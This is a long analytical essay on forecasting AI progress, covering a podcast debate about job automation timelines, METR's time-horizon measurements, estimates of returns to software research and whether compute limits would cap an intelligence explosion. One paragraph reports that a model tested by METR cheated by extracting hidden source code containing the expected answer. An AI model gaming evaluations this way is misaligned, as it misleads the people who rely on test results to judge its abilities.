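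These results support Erdil's description of jobs. They support his date less strongly, because they don't show how quickly AI will take over the remaining parts of a job. At OpenAI, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

### Did reasoning cost only 1%?

Patel replied to the unlock count mainly with an argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who popularised the word "unhobbling". On this view, language models are already something like young AGIs, but the way people train and use them holds them back. Their training data includes little about working in Slack or Gmail, and they get only a few minutes' worth of context about a job. Removing such limits should be easier than discovering a new kind of intelligence.

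Patel asked why a model would need much more compute to learn to work on a computer for long periods. He said that turning a model trained on internet text into ChatGPT took perhaps 1% more compute, and that reasoning, which had looked like a very hard problem, took a similarly small amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success).

Besiroglu answered that adding reasoning to models looks easy only because of what people had built over the previous decade. In 2015, a team that wanted a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of GPUs and the skill to train on them, trillions of words of data, and ways to make the model run fast enough to train through practice and to sell. The last 1% of the work was easy because all this already existed. He thought agency might be similar. In three or five years, people might find that the step that finally produced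 it was fairly simple, even though the supporting work had taken years.

Patel objected that researchers in 2015 had nothing on which to build reasoning, while by 2025 they had a model with broad knowledge and several methods for training it further. Erdil doubted that this was the right base. AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess without human examples, had seemed just as impressive in its day, but it didn't work very well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics and other fields.

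Besiroglu is right that the total compute for an unlock includes the compute for everything that had to come before it. But this also weakens his count, because if most of the compute for reasoning went into foundations that later capabilities share, the next unlock might not take another three orders of magnitude. Patel's position then depends on whether language models are such a foundation for agency. Since 2025 they have been a far better one than AlphaZero was for mathematics. The evidence is OpenAI's research agents, though how much extra compute they needed is a separate question.

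### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox gave Erdil and Besiroglu a more general reason to think that the missing capabilities would be hard. It is the observation that AI tends to master what people find difficult long before it masters what they find easy. Computers could multiply 100-digit numbers before they could do almost anything else, and formal proof systems can handle long chains of deduction that confuse most people. Computers later mastered chess and Go, but Claude still could not pick up a cup.

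Besiroglu gave Patel an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection has worked on movement and perception for a very long time. These abilities, which everyone shares, look simple because evolution has made human brains extremely good at them. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess is far more recent. Evolution has had little time to make people good at such things, and they made only a small difference to survival. People are therefore bad at them in absolute terms, and a machine can overtake them easily.

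The skills people admire in each other are therefore a poor guide to what an AI can do. People who win programming contests are usually good engineers, but the two abilities are less closely linked in AIs. Besiroglu said OpenAI's o3-mini was probably the best model at contest problems but wasn't the best at helping him write code.

Because of the paradox, Erdil also expects AIs' speed advantage over people to keep shrinking as they take on tasks for which evolution has prepared people better. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work of agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research. So he doesn't assume, as AI 2027 does, that the first AIs able to do a researcher's job will work 30 times as fast as the researcher.

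Patel used the evolutionary argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He said that animals can't do remote work either, and that people differ from them in being able to make a long plan and carry it out in an unfamiliar place. If that ability evolved recently, AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that giving an AI all the abilities of an animal might be enough to reach AGI. He thought people surpassed animals because language and culture gave them much better training data. Without it, he thought, a person dropped into a strange environment would do only slightly better than an animal.

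The two sides disagreed about whether sustained, goal-directed work is an old ability or a new one, and the paradox alone can't settle that. A lion stalking a gazelle pursues a goal for a long time, but a month of work on a large program also depends on reading, writing and abstract planning. The paradox explains well why robots lag behind chatbots. But work on a computer mixes old and new abilities, so it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever AI still can't do must have been old.

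### METR's time horizon

The best evidence for an earlier date was METR's finding, which Patel cited, that the length of task an AI can complete was doubling every seven months. He said that by 2030 AIs might be able to complete tasks that take people a month or a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in the spring of 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about three months of full-time work at the start of 2030 and nine months at the end of that year, so Patel's extrapolation was about right.

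A task's length here is again the time it takes a human, and the AI often finishes sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the time horizon is measured. METR pays professionals to do its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually averages the times of successful attempts to get each task's length. It runs an AI on each task six times, then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

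An AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of everything that takes two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals are also new to each task, so METR's two-hour tasks are ones a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

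Erdil told Patel that to make a usable test, METR had to choose compact, closed tasks with clear scores. He recalled one in which the AI has to reduce a model's error on a dataset, and another in which it has to repair a partly scrambled model. He said that AI researchers don't work on problems like these. A person who solved them would probably make a good researcher, because that person would also have many ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test, but an AI might lack those abilities.

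METR likewise says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. It found that AIs did worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, although it has found similar exponential growth in other fields.

On METR's own tasks, progress since the interview has been faster than the trend Patel quoted. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about three doublings in a year, while the seven-month trend would have produced fewer than two. But METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the chart can't show how far beyond that the newest models have gone.

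Cheating by models has made the measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

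The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler posted *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* on the forum *LessWrong*. This reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts that failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a curve of this shape, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

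The rate of improvement on these tasks is therefore much better established than any single horizon. Erdil's objection is about other kinds of work, so more careful measurements on the same tasks can't resolve it.

### Messy work

METR tested part of that objection in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects. The changes had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After correcting for this strictness, METR found that roughly half of the AI changes would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

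METR doesn't conclude that the AIs were incapable of acceptable work. The AIs had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. Better models still have the problem, as Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* (2026) shows with a table of benchmark results from September. On FrontierCode, which tests whether code is ready to merge, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6 Astra 53%. METR's study and FrontierCode use different tasks, so these scores can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

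METR has also extended its tests towards judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is real AI research, close to what Erdil meant when he called METR's earlier tasks artificial.

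The most direct comparison uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often AIs succeed at their employees' real tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to calculate the length of task that AIs complete successfully 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart would give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

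| Source | Work | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Self-contained software tasks | 50% | 16 hours or more |
| METR's chart, as Naam reports it | Self-contained software tasks | 80% | About 4 hours |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's research tasks | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's research tasks | 35% | 4 to 8 hours |
| Naam, from OpenAI's data | OpenAI's research tasks | 80% | About 16 minutes |
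| Naam, from Google's data | Google's internal tasks | 80% | About 9 minutes |

The rows involve different models, and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, but they still support Erdil's claim that METR's tasks make AIs look more capable of research than they are. They give less support to the idea that AIs are barely improving at real work. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the tasks that took two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. At that level of reliability, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the trend Erdil dismissed. At 80% reliability, Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted, so the measured rate of improvement depends on how often the AI has to succeed.

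The higher standard is the relevant one for a worker who can do everything in a remote job. Requiring 80% success instead of about 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of about four on METR's tasks and about ten on OpenAI's. Many failures in real work must therefore have causes other than the length of the task, such as unclear instructions or missing context, and an AI that can work for longer won't necessarily avoid them.

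## Does research effort pay off enough to feed on itself?

A date of 2045 is hard to reconcile with AIs greatly speeding up their own development, so Patel put the case for an intelligence explosion to Besiroglu. AIs doing software research would find ways to run copies of themselves more cheaply. The same chips would then run more AI researchers, who would find further savings. Besiroglu agreed that such savings were already large, estimating that running a model with GPT-4's abilities had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. He said the logic seemed fine, but he thought the outcome depended on how much progress each round of research would produce.

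He also objected that AIs would run short of computing power for experiments. For now, we can assume that thinking is the only input to research.

### Two forces and one ratio

Besiroglu said that past discoveries make researchers more productive, but that the easy discoveries run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate how progress can slow even as the workforce grows. They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs then running need four and a half months.

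But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half, and later doublings take even less time. Research gets harder in both cases. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Economists express this with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy. Let A be the efficiency of software, meaning how much a fixed amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. Then

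growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent β combines Besiroglu's two forces and is positive if each percentage gain gets harder to find as software improves.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort (R) grows at a steady rate, software efficiency (A) can grow at a steady rate only if the boost from extra researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows r times as fast as R, so each doubling of effort eventually produces r doublings of efficiency.

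Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, that is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. If the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight months, so the model must break down before then. With β = 1 and r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If the first again takes a month, software still doubles about seven times in the first year, improving about 170-fold, but fewer than four times in the second.

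An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a very fast start. Eth and Davidson guess that automating AI research would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. They calculate that even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would improve 30-fold in just under a year if the first doubling took a month. They think this is perhaps similar to what AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

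### Estimates from five kinds of software

A year before the interview, the two guests and a colleague had tried to measure r in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how much each update improves its play, and the researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. From 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024, they estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

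For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. They started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and used the single observation in each field to narrow that range.

| Field | Measure of progress | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time saved for the same strength of play | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
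| Computer vision | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency in learning from examples, doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Efficiency, doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) | Efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

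The chess range follows from the standard error, while the others come directly from the researchers' calculations. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in the abstract of a paper on these solvers that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

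The choice of input measure can easily move an estimate across the threshold. For computer vision, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of authors gives 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If the relevant effort had instead doubled every eight months, the result would be 0.89. A narrow count, such as the number of researchers working on the best systems, often grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Erdil and colleagues say they had too little data to choose between measures in a principled way.

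Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which explains the results for a wider audience, points out another mismatch. The loop depends on how much compute AIs need to run, but the computer vision data measure how much compute models need for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples they need.

The chess data have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They measure something close to the computing power a program needs to run, but they use tests as the measure of research input, and tests require computing power as well as human ideas. The best estimate of r therefore doesn't isolate the returns to thinking. The causation may also run the other way, if developers run more tests when they see a promising line of work. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

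### Ambiguous, but not negative

Besiroglu told Patel that the estimates were "a bit ambiguous" about whether the loop would accelerate or merely produce exponential growth, and that the data were not great. Strictly exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence, but the chess results imply growth that is close to exponential. Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392, so each doubling would take only 6% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the doubling time would still be less than twice its starting value.

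r seems to be much higher in software than in the economy as a whole. For US productivity, earlier research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data. At those values, a feedback loop would fade quickly. In software, four of the five central estimates are above 1 and the fifth is just below it. Epoch AI called it very plausible that r exceeds 1 in software, although it gave the most weight to the chess estimate and didn't consider the evidence strong.

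Even the American figure is less reliable than it looks, because research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that the data can't show that one affected the other. Anyone arguing that ideas always get harder to find would need evidence besides the low American figure.

Besiroglu sounded more doubtful at the end of the same answer, saying that even if experiments were not very important, the evidence suggested that "maybe" growth would not be faster than exponential. That goes slightly further than his own estimates, which leave the matter open. His case against a software-only explosion depends much more on his claims about computing power.

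### A more favourable reading

Eth and Davidson think r is probably higher, but they work largely from the same data. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both Forethought papers draw heavily on Besiroglu's 2024 work. The two groups' conclusions therefore aren't independent evidence, and most of the difference between them comes from how each group uses the same figures.

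Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant to advanced AI than chess is. They also cite a preliminary, internal Epoch analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models as for vision. Their own estimate of r for algorithms in general is about 4, because the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. They advise readers to treat this estimate with great caution.

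They then raise their estimate to account for two kinds of progress that aren't in the data. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from other improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or making it think faster, and this might as much as double r. New capabilities might double it again, since an AI that does better research contributes more to the loop even if it costs the same to run. The range is then about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all this progress happened while researchers had more computing power every year. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

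Some upward adjustment seems right, because the loop depends on how much useful research a chip can do, and the data cover only part of that. But the size of the adjustment is guesswork, and each factor of two is larger than the gap between the vision estimate and 1. The adjustment may also count extra progress without the effort behind it. If separate teams developed the fine-tuning methods, the growth of those teams belongs in the calculation too. The final range extends well above and well below 1, much like the estimates Besiroglu called ambiguous.

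Recent figures for AI companies leave the same doubt. A forum post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while effective research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. The returns to labour look high if labour caused nearly all of the improvement, but they must be weak if hardware did. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make a similar point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their growth rates for a leading laboratory, 1.1 for algorithms and 0.85 for labour, give an r of about 1.3 if labour is the only input. When they allow for computing power, the effective returns fall below 1.

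Even if r is above 1 when AIs take over the research, it can't stay there forever, because at the physical limits of software more research would achieve nothing and r would be zero. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Eth and Davidson doubt that human ability is close to the limit. They add that the first AIs able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Even the lower end of that range would allow a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings.

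### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates so far concern what would happen after AIs had taken over all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are at universities. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, that requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

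- the return to research, which is their version of r and counts people, experiments and AI labour together as effort;
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AIs;
- how strongly AI capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms.

If AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. The last two numbers then multiply to 1, leaving the familiar condition that r must be above 1.

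Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They get 6.5 for the third number from the relation between this score and training compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

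They put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly made programmers faster. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. With the 9% figure, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs.

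Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Also, when engineers work faster, research as a whole speeds up by less than they do. The true figure is therefore probably below 9%.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't make that calculation, but they expect the figure to be rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

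The return to research is the other weak point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut that is valid only when progress is steady. When Erdil and colleagues tried the same shortcut on the chess data, it gave 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate. If the shortcut overstates the return here too, the loop is weaker than the calculation suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort unchanged, that would raise the return to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining loop. The calculation is more useful for identifying what AI companies should measure than for determining whether the threshold has been crossed.

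An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AIs learn to improve only one of them. Even if that step comes to need almost no computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AIs can improve the other step as well. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

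Even a lasting acceleration could be gradual if AI researchers can't work well in parallel. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, one of Cunningham's co-authors, on how this could delay a singularity after research is automated. In the standard formula, if r is again 1.2 but λ is only 0.3, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87. If the first doubling takes a month, the explosion takes about two and a half years instead of less than eight months.

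## Would limited computing power cap the speed-up?

Besiroglu's main objection to a software-only explosion was that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. If AIs multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute. The speed-up then depends on how much the extra thinking helps when experiment compute (the computing power a company keeps for trying out ideas, apart from final training runs and serving customers) hardly grows.

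### Besiroglu's evidence

Software has tended to improve about as fast as hardware. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software improves roughly 30% a year, which he said basically matches Moore's law. The match is loose, since doubling every two years means growing 41% a year. AI algorithms improved about as fast as traditional software until deep learning arrived, then sped up when training compute did, which suggests that algorithmic progress may depend on compute.

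He added that new algorithms and architectures mostly come from companies with many GPUs, rather than from universities or small institutes, and that many of the biggest ideas of recent years were about using hardware well. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was designed to exploit parallel computing. FlashAttention runs the transformer's central operation more efficiently. The Chinchilla scaling law tells developers how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Erdil thought that someone working with far less compute 10 or 15 years earlier probably wouldn't even have come up with the right kind of innovation.

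All this makes it likely that compute matters, but it is little help in estimating how much progress would slow without more of it. Patel objected that two trends can rise together without one causing the other. Companies with many GPUs also employ many of the best researchers, so either could explain their record. FlashAttention also partly supports the other side, because its inventors got more out of the same chips by thinking, which is what AI 2027 predicts AIs will do.

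Patel suggested asking AI researchers, but Besiroglu didn't trust them on this point. He said they tend to overstate the role of ideas, for example by crediting a result to an insight from statistical mechanics because reviewers find that more compelling.

### Laboratories that won with less

Patel's best counterexample was OpenAI, which overtook Google DeepMind with much less compute. He recalled published emails in which Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed how far ahead DeepMind was in computing power, and he thought Anthropic was now doing something similar to OpenAI. Kokotajlo had made the same argument to Patel two weeks earlier, while discussing whether inventions come mostly from lucky tinkering. He said that if they did, giant companies running huge numbers of experiments would progress proportionally faster than small ones, but start-ups with a clear vision and a few excellent researchers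 keep beating them.

Erdil replied that "either one can be the bottleneck". A company with a dysfunctional culture wastes its compute, so a better-run rival can win with less. He compared this to an army, which needs both good leadership and soldiers, because even excellent generals won't get very far with 100 men.

He is right that these cases are compatible with his view. They suggest that good judgement was scarcer than compute at some of the richest companies, in which case AIs with better judgement would help a lot at first. But Erdil was asking about a later stage, and how many orders of magnitude more efficient software could become before compute held it back. He said people have poor intuitions about this because nobody has seen a whole industry try to work with a thirtieth of its compute. A single researcher working with that little can still learn from everyone else's experiments.

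Besiroglu knew of AI companies that give several pre-training teams different amounts of compute and different numbers of people, and he asked them to publish the results. He didn't expect the results to change his mind much. Companies rarely let one input far outgrow the other, because it is inefficient, so the ratio of compute to people would vary much less between teams than it would change during an intelligence explosion.

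### A ceiling on research speed

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [(1 − s) × L^ρ + s × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, K is experiment compute and Y is the speed of research, each measured as a multiple of its present level. The weight s represents how much compute matters at present, and ρ represents how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^(1−s) × K^s, so each doubling of labour speeds up research by the same percentage. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements.

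Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed s^(1/ρ). With s = 0.5 and ρ = −1, an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the speed of research. When ρ is 0 or more, Y has no upper limit.

A ceiling also weakens the feedback loop. Once research is near its maximum speed, further AI labour adds almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if ρ is below 0, explosive growth is possible only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which they find fairly implausible. But the height of the ceiling still matters. If research could run at up to 1,000 times its present speed, AIs could make centuries' worth of progress before the limit had much effect.

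### What the survey can and can't settle

The interviews include one figure to try in the formula. In Patel's version of Kokotajlo's survey, researchers with a thirtieth of their compute make a third of their usual progress. None of the guests worked out what this implies, but in the formula it means that Y = 1/3 when K = 1/30 and L = 1. That single result can't determine both ρ and s, because for every ρ there is some s that fits.

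In this formula, multiplying both inputs by 30 multiplies the output by 30. A company with its present compute and 30 times the labour would therefore work ten times as fast, whatever ρ is. The versions differ only beyond that point.

| ρ | s that fits Patel's figure | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling | Ceiling if the answer is 22% instead of a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 100x | None | None |
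| −0.2 | 0.25 | 58x | About 980x | About 160x |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 27x | About 37x | About 16x |
| −1 | 0.07 | 14x | About 14x | About 8x |

In AI 2027, superhuman AI researchers supply about 900 times as much labour as the human staff and make research go 25 times as fast. Patel's figure is consistent both with a value of ρ at which they could easily reach that speed and with one at which no amount of labour would be enough.

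The last column of the table uses the 22% that Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the Slack poll, in which respondents considered a tenth of the compute rather than a thirtieth. With that figure, the ceiling at ρ = −0.5 drops from above 25x to below it.

The same poll asked how much faster people would work with ten times their compute, and the median answer was 1.18 times. Combined with the 60% that the poll found for a tenth of the compute, this is enough to solve for both unknowns, giving a ρ of about −0.58 and a ceiling of about 38x. But if the median had been 1.3, the ceiling would have been about 200x, and at 1.5 it would have been in the hundreds of thousands. The poll's six answers ranged from 1.01 to more than 1.5. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median was between 1.2 and 2, towards the high end. So Erdil is right to complain that guesses about modest changes in compute,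 even if they are roughly right, can't show what happens after an enormous increase in labour.

Longer conversations with AI researchers haven't narrowed the range much. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time experiments take would limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. They guessed that overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

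AI 2027's later multipliers, 250 and 2,000, exceed most of the ceilings in the table. AI 2027 can reject those ceilings without contradiction by treating research taste as something other than labour. If better taste makes each experiment twice as informative, that has the same effect as doubling K, which doubles the ceiling. Kokotajlo could therefore accept Erdil's view of labour and compute and still expect an explosion, as long as AIs' taste kept improving.

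### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

Epoch AI had no data on AI research, so it argued in a blog post from other parts of the economy, where inputs often complement each other. It cited a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought a value like this would make a software-only singularity stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

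Tom Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published the day after the first interview. He calculated that with s = 0.5, a ρ of −0.4 would limit research to about six times its present speed. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

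He gave several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of having more workers, while AIs would also become smarter and faster. They also tend to be lower over short periods than over long ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent production methods suited to their new mix of inputs, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

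Davidson also argued that AI companies need only one successful route. If large experiments are the bottleneck, AIs can, for example, work on the software that turns a model into an agent. They can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results, an option with no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

His own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the exact value makes little difference until total research labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. He gave a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

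Davidson argues persuasively that a number from manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research. His case for a ρ near 0 is weaker, because it rests mainly on his view that low ceilings are implausible. A maximum below 10x seems wrong to him, and he finds even one below 30x "kinda implausible". He bases this on his own thinking and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and he cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of their friends at AI companies. The argument for a high ceiling therefore rests on much the same kind of intuition as AI 2027.

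Both sides have paid less attention to s, which affects the ceiling just as much. Davidson set s at 0.5 for convenience, which gives a ceiling of 32x when ρ = −0.2. The value of s that fits Patel's figure gives 980x at the same ρ. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, s is the share it spends on experiment compute, so it could be looked up in the company's accounts.

The value of s also changes. When the inputs are complements and compute grows faster than the staff, people become the scarcer input, so s falls and the ceiling rises. In the table's ρ = −0.5 row, if the company gets ten times as much compute and hires nobody, the ceiling goes from 37 times its original speed to almost 300 times its new, slightly higher speed. A company that had bought chips faster than it hired for several years before automating its research would therefore have more room to accelerate.

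### Compute, or experiments?

Patel also replied to the bottleneck argument by saying that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If AIs make training ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments with models of a given ability. The second input then grows along with the first, without any new hardware. Davidson makes the same point and thinks it completely undermines the original objection, which assumed that an essential input was fixed.

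A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models. More efficient software doesn't let a company run more of these, because its largest models also become more capable.

Whitfill and Wu tested both versions using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond by buying a lot more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how strong this response is. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing power leads companies to use 2% more of it per employee. The speed-up has a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

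When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead counted frontier-sized experiments, by dividing research compute by training compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay, even as computing got cheaper.

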